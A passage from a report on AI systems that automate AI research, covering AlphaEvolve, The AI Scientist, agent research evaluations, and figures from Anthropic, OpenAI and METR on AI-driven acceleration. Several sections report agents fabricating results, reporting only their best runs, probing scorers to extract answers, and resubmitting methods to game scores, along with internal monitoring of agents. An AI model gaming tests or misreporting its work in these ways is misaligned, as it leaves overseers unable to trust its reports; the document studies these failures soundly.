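- **Running language models.** AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel in the type of network that most language models use, by up to 32.5%.
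- **Chip design.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into a coming version of its AI chip, the TPU.

Google reported these figures itself, and outsiders cannot check most of them. But they are modest enough to be believable, and a company can measure such savings much more easily than the quality of a research idea.

The Gemini figures also show why a large gain in one part can become a small gain overall. Making a kernel 23% faster reduces its running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. So even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. To shorten it further, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts too.

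### How slowly the gain comes back

The faster kernel helps AlphaEvolve only after engineers check and install it, Google trains a new Gemini with it, and the new model replaces the old one inside AlphaEvolve. The search for a kernel may take days, but the whole cycle takes months because it includes training a large language model.

Suppose every cycle cuts training time by another 1%. After n cycles, training takes 0.99<sup>n</sup> of the original time, so the number of cycles needed to halve it is

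n = ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 69.

With two cycles a year, that would take about 35 years. If each cycle also freed another 0.7% of Google's computers, and Google used them for training, doubling the amount of training Google can do in a given time would take 41 cycles, or about 20 years.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because AlphaEvolve can work on many components at once. If it found ten separate savings of 1% in each cycle, halving the training time would take only about 7 cycles, or three and a half years. But the calculation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes the savings never run out. A kernel that is already close to the chip's limit can't keep getting 23% faster.

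Faster training also doesn't by itself produce a better model. If Google trains the next Gemini in the same way, only 1% faster, AlphaEvolve gets a language model that is no better at suggesting programs. To get a better one, Google has to use the saved computing time for more training or more experiments, and 1% more of either would make very little difference. Most of the progress from one Gemini to the next must therefore come from other sources.

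A more direct way to improve Gemini would be to train it on what AlphaEvolve discovers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve's progress can be distilled into the underlying language models in this way. That would improve the model's knowledge, not just lower the cost of training it. DeepMind has not given a figure for how much this helps.

The saving in people's time may matter more than the 1% saving in computing, because faster engineering could let researchers try ideas sooner and so speed up progress. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. But this applies only to the kind of task AlphaEvolve can do, and researchers still do everything else at their old speed.

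### What people still have to supply

AlphaEvolve can only work on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks that require manual experiments. Many decisions in AI research are also hard to score, such as which ability a new model should have or whether a surprising result deserves a year of work.

Even where a score is possible, finding a good one can be difficult. In the announcement, Google DeepMind says it tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered a hidden constraint only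 when they saw AlphaEvolve's results, and then had to change the problem or the scoring. The two accounts are compatible if the first setup is quick and the later corrections are slow. The experts had to interpret the results of each run and decide what to change, which resembles the job Pitrat kept for himself with CAIA.

*Waypoint* (2026) shows how much people may prepare even for a narrow engineering problem. It used OpenEvolve, a free program similar to AlphaEvolve, to look for quick rules for dividing matrix multiplications into blocks on ordinary processors, much the same problem as AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel. Before running OpenEvolve, the developers collected the matrix sizes that language models commonly use, found the best division for each with a slower exhaustive method, and wrote six starting programs based on different ideas. For example, one began from the sizes of the processor's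 fast memories, and another from the best way to split work among its cores. OpenEvolve could then change and combine these ideas and compare the results with the best divisions already found.

### Wider use by 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, says that AlphaEvolve has gone from trials to a core part of Google's infrastructure. Google now regularly uses it to help design its next generation of TPUs. It also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, it reduced unnecessary writes to storage by 20%.

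Some customers report much larger gains than Google did with Gemini. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran some of its models about four times as fast. Perhaps these companies had tuned their programs less than Google had, leaving more to improve. If so, AlphaEvolve's gains should shrink as it works through the untuned parts. The report doesn't include a new figure for Gemini's training time, which would have been the best evidence of whether Google's gains are growing.

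The loop through chip design is even slower than the one through Gemini, because AlphaEvolve benefits only once Google has manufactured the chips and put them to use. By May 2025, Google had accepted AlphaEvolve's circuit for an upcoming TPU. A year later, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, was still describing a circuit from AlphaEvolve, apparently the same one, as part of the next generation of chips.

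*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system that Meta uses to write kernels for its content recommendation models on several kinds of AI chip. *CAKE* (2026) reports using agents to rewrite a kernel for a newer generation of Nvidia chips. The final version was about 14% faster on average than the first working version, but this does not show whether it is faster than the best kernels written by people.

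Researchers outside the large companies can use the method too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several free systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Its developers could not run AlphaEvolve, so the comparison doesn't control for how much compute each system used. Still, it suggests that much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from a general method that others can copy.

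### Why companies paid for it

Google had reason to fund this work even if it did not believe in bootstrapping. Novikov and colleagues chose parts of Google's computing that run constantly for long periods, where even a small improvement is valuable. The new scheduling rule would be worth having even if Google never trained another Gemini, and the faster kernel saves money on the next one. Google also sells the method to its cloud customers. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a trial version for Google Cloud in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026.

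Neural architecture search was also attractive because its results were useful immediately. Companies spent heavily on it in the late 2010s, and even a small gain in accuracy gave them a better image classifier. Zoph and Le added their word-prediction cell to TensorFlow so other programmers could use it.

AlphaEvolve's early results were useful to people who had no interest in AlphaEvolve itself, so Google could recover its costs at each step without waiting for the gains to build on one another. CAIA had much less to offer a funder, because when it took over one of its modules from Pitrat, the main benefit was that he had more time to work on CAIA.

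## The AI Scientist and tests of automated AI researchers

The AI Scientist is a system that takes a topic in machine learning and produces a complete research paper about it. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the first version in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, which wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Unlike AlphaEvolve, The AI Scientist has to find its own research question. Pitrat wanted CAIA to become an artificial AI scientist in much the same sense.

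### How the system writes a paper

The AI Scientist consists of instructions and ordinary code wrapped around existing language models. In the later version, OpenAI's o3 proposes the ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code for the experiments. The work has four phases:

1. The system proposes research questions, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of academic papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
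2. It writes and runs the experiments. It first gets a simple version working, then tunes the settings, carries out the main plan, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter.
3. It writes the paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and graphs, and looks for related work to cite.
4. A component called the Automated Reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

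The first version needed a template, a working experiment that a person had written for it to modify. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a version that writes its own starting code and explores many variants of it, arranged in a tree. If a variant crashes, the system may try to repair it. Of those that run, a language model picks the most promising to develop further, and the best one at the end of each stage becomes the starting point for the next. The system takes from several hours to more than 15 hours to produce a paper.

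The Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues tested it on papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes all its decisions. They compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent some papers to two separate committees.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
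| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Average accuracy on the two groups | 66% | 66% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, though they note that the two sets of papers differ. Average accuracy is equal, but the human committees rejected many good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones. Accepting bad papers is the worse fault in a system that can produce papers cheaply, because somebody then has to find the good ones.

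### The peer-review trial

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed reports of ideas that had not worked. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all. Its human reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The other two fell short. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted only 32%. Lu and colleagues judged that none of their three papers met the main conference's standard.

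People selected the papers but did not edit them. They kept the most promising outputs at each stage, then chose the final three because they fit the workshop's topic, had code that correctly carried out the idea, and were properly formatted. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but checking whether code tests an idea is skilled work. The trial therefore shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but it does not show that the system can tell which of its papers are acceptable.

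### Stronger models and more computing

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with language models ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers from later models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Running more experiments per paper, up to 30, also raised the average score, but the average stayed between about 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale.

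Sakana AI calls the relation between models and paper quality a scaling law and expects future versions to be much more capable. The trend is probably real, but the Automated Reviewer that scored the papers is also a language model. It may have rewarded newer models for writing more fluently as well as for doing better research.

Like AlphaEvolve, The AI Scientist gets better as its language models do, but Lu and colleagues don't report using any of its findings to build stronger models.

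### An independent test of the earlier version

Before the workshop trial, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the version that needed a template. The task was to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Baumgart, then an undergraduate, spent about 15 hours writing the template. The AI Scientist received two starting ideas and added ten of its own.

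The AI Scientist rated all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data. Five of the experiments never ran because the system couldn't fix its coding errors. Some of the others tested the wrong thing. In one, the system was supposed to vary a number between 2 and 5 but left it at 2. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and reported an improvement that the new method could not have produced.

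The seven finished papers cited a median of five sources. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's reviewer rejected all seven but missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted. Human reviewers had rejected the one paper it accepted.

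Beel and colleagues compared The AI Scientist's papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper took about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work. Their test covered one small dataset and one template. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so many of these faults may have disappeared since.

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues found that the later version of the AI Scientist sometimes fabricated results when an experiment went badly. They also found that it repeated experiments and reported only the best outcome. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, replied that his team does not advise people to publish the system's output unchecked.

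### Two unpublished research questions

Peer review is a noisy test even for papers written by humans. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One question was how a chatbot's personality traits are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a table of data differs from what a model has learned to handle. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper,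 and one of the paper's authors then graded its work as a conference reviewer would.

Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and web access. People intervened only to fix a software bug, grant the extension, and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but they did not. The researchers who wrote the original papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

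Nevertheless, the personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, mainly because of how the agents responded when an early experiment failed. The detector agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial data, and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't establish this. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

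Both agents had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the weaknesses that the human graders later criticised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have started again. They also stopped with more than half their model credits unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software, in case their own setup had caused the problems. This agent found a suitable real dataset, but most of the other problems recurred. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Earlier, in a small attempt to have one AI system build a better AI researcher, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions using records of pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based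 on single examples, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, since the agents' own reviewers reached the same verdict. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the original authors had worked for months and the agents had to deliver a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

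### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic gave agents problems that could be scored automatically, and the results were much better. The company's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents worked on a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model teaches a stronger one.

In the main task, a model must predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. The agents have to find a way of training the strong model on these labels so that it does nearly as well as if it had learned from correct ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the share of the gap that a method closes:

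share closed = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% then scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.75, rated labels as more reliable when examples that the strong model represents as similar had the same label. It then trained the strong model on only the half of the examples with the more reliable labels.

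The scores don't compare the agents and people on equal terms. The researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for far more hours. The agents could also check their scores as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. In some cases they extracted the answers by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On a programming task, they ran the code to find out whether it was correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

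Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked on mathematics and programming. The best method improved results on both, but the other helped only with mathematics. They then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect that they applied it poorly, but the test provides no evidence that the method helps at full scale.

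People also gave each agent a different, loosely defined direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and ended with lower scores.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores on several benchmarks.

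Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores so that any method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero, and they disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, after up to eight hours of work each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, for two reasons:

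- The human researchers could not see their results and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run the experiment might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.
- The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly luck.

They add that the volunteers may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

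Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results this time. Perhaps the agents needed less direction because they all began by surveying the literature. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

In another experiment, which came close to a step in a bootstrap, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that test, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment aimed to improve the successor's behaviour rather than its research ability,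 so it does not show that the successor could do the next step more effectively.

### Problems with a score and problems without one

These studies suggest that agents do better when a program can score their results than when somebody must judge which question matters or what a failure means. A plausible reason is that an agent with a quick and reliable score can try 150 methods and keep the best, even if most of them are bad. Without such a score, it has to decide whether a failed experiment shows that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was poor, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents got this wrong.

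*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar weakness in other sciences. Researchers at American national laboratories proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

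But the tests differ in more than whether a score was available. Anthropic's agents only had to beat particular human attempts, while those of Kirgis and colleagues had to meet the standard of a top conference. It would be fairer to judge the same work on both technical quality and the value of its ideas, and a larger experiment in 2026 did this. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, on topics that people had chosen. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores for 202 of them and comparable human papers, out of 10:

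| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents were well ahead on technical quality and slightly behind on ideas. This fits the pattern, but the judges were also AI systems, whose ability to judge novelty is in doubt.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good judgement, since trying many different ideas may work as well as choosing the right one. Their argument is reasonable when a trial takes half an hour on one processor, but much less so when a trial takes days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems where trials take that long.

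In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps people make the next one safe. They argue that much of this research is hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with serious, unnoticed errors that leave people falsely confident. In a bootstrap, such errors could pass from one version to the next.

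Wen and colleagues hope to eventually bootstrap from research problems that a program can score to those it can't. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a stronger model, people could train AI researchers on problems where human judgement is the only guide and is often wrong. This would require a method that works in general, and the one they tried at full scale had no clear effect.

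## How far AI companies have automated their own research

Companies that build language models now use them for much of their own research and engineering, and some publish figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development (AI R&D) in August. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

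The share of code that AI writes, the share of work it leads and the acceleration of progress are different measures, though people often treat them as the same. AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its research if researchers spent the time they saved checking that code or waiting for experiments to finish. Only the acceleration of progress is direct evidence for or against Pitrat's prediction that a bootstrap starts slowly and then speeds up.

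### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the share of lines of code merged into the company's shared codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The share was a low single-digit percentage until February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The true share may be above 80%, because Anthropic can't trace every line, and other programs generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that the share depends heavily on which code is counted, and that nobody knows how to calculate from it how much faster engineers work. Redwood still thinks the share of merged lines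 is worth tracking.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a similar figure in October 2024, when he said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Coding agents have come into wide use since then, so the figure is a poor guide to Google today.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

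Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this much code implies. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce, whichever of several economic models he used. A common textbook formula shows why the answer can be well below 8. Suppose research output is proportional to

code<sup>a</sup> × other work<sup>1−a</sup>,

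where a is the share of their time that researchers spend on code, and the other work includes choosing questions and interpreting results. If a is 0.4, and code rises eightfold while the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.3. Extra code is worth less and less when nobody has more ideas to test with it.

Kwa assumed that lines of code are as good and as concise as they were before 2025. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the formula gives 1.7. Kwa warns that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

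More code also means more work for the people who review it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on old code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Pitrat had a similar problem with CAIA, which suggested improvements faster than he could make them.

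### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of a small part of AI research. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

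Real training is unlikely to speed up this much, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and companies have already tuned their own code. When AlphaEvolve worked on such code at Google, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The test is more useful for comparing models, and Claude's results on it improved greatly in less than a year.

A model's ability to decide what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher took a wrong turn that wasted time, and found 129. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Claude Opus 4.5's idea better than the researcher's in 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

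The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The company therefore repeated it with 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude seems to be getting better at noticing a bad direction, but the results don't show that it would choose better than a researcher over a whole project. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, outside researchers gave agents whole projects, and the main problem was that the agents made poor decisions after early failures.

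### What it means for Claude to lead the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels and gives the August results, from which the last two shares in this table follow by subtraction:

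| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

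"Leads" is weaker than it sounds, because a person still sets the task and supervises the work. Even so, the figure has risen very fast, from less than 1% in February to 26% six months later.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was in effect judging how much of the work Claude had done. It might overstate its own share. Even fair ratings could be wrong, because people do some of their thinking without writing it down, and that thinking is missing from the records.

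The share of tasks led by AI can also rise without AI taking over any work that people did before. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month under close human direction, then gives agents another 35 to lead that it would never have had time for. AI now leads 26% of the tasks (35 of 135), although people direct as many as ever. The extra tasks may also be less valuable, since the team had been willing to leave them undone. Anthropic's 26% probably includes both work that people used to direct and work that would otherwise not have been done, and the two would affect the pace of research very differently.

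People can review only a tiny part of what the agents do. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. A monitoring program checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second program, which examines the work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

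### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached this goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance both AI and its safety.

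The definition does not specify how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at researchers' real tasks, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both short and long tasks. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since an intern who asks for help is still useful.

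According to OpenAI, by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices it charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that members of the research organisation worked. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked.

OpenAI counts agent-days by how long agents run, whatever they achieve, so an agent-day is not equivalent to a person's day of work. Four agents that each spend a day trying the same idea and failing count as four agent-days. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but its supply of computing grew a lot over the same period. OpenAI does not try to separate the effect of the agents from that of the added computing.

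One of its charts breaks down the agents' work by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents did more work in every phase in August than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers now ask other teams for help with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

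### Whether the models are improving faster

OpenAI does not estimate how much faster its models are improving. It says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures on code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will slow it down. The writer Ramez Naam, who asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, read OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. That would be consistent with agents doing more and more work without getting much better at the hard parts.

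Anthropic estimates how much AI speeds up its own work. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model in September 2026, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

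The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

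METR judges that the pace in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions are still rare.

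If the pace exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase from 1 to 2, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That is just short of a doubling, so METR's central estimate does not clearly contradict the finding in the Opus 5.5 card. The uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could be above or below a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

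There are several reasons why METR's estimate could be too high:

- The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI systems are also best at improving results that they can score automatically, so progress may have accelerated much less on messier work.
- The comparison depends on the earlier rate. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.
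- Anthropic's index may give more weight to the abilities that have improved most. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it differs from Epoch's public index because it contains more programming and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

The last point makes Anthropic's index a worse measure of AI in general but perhaps a better one for bootstrapping. Todd thinks the ability to program as an agent matters more than mathematics for starting a feedback loop, and so recommends watching Anthropic's index most closely.

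METR's researchers do not seem to have found what they hoped to find. According to thezvi, they had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no important obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and has no confidence in that conclusion.

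A doubled pace is still well below the gains in output that Anthropic's employees now report. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated a multiple of around 12 on average, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

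METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic thought the March figure somewhat too high, and cited METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents may also be right about the tasks they have in mind, even if their work as a whole speeds up much less. For example, someone who writes a program in one hour instead of twelve, but then waits three days for an experiment to run, gets the result only a little sooner.

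This is the first measured acceleration that probably comes from AI helping to build AI. Pitrat never measured one in CAIA, and although the systems that rewrote their own code improved their scores, there was no evidence that the improvement was getting faster. But METR compared only two periods, which isn't enough to show that the next rise in speed will be as large or arrive sooner, as an accelerating bootstrap would require.

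### What an outside check would need

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Those companies have mixed motives. When METR published its report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But Anthropic had also promised safety measures that depend on the pace of progress.

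METR had more access than any outsider before it, but readers still cannot check its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. His argument is reasonable, but it means the public must trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% that METR attributes to AI.

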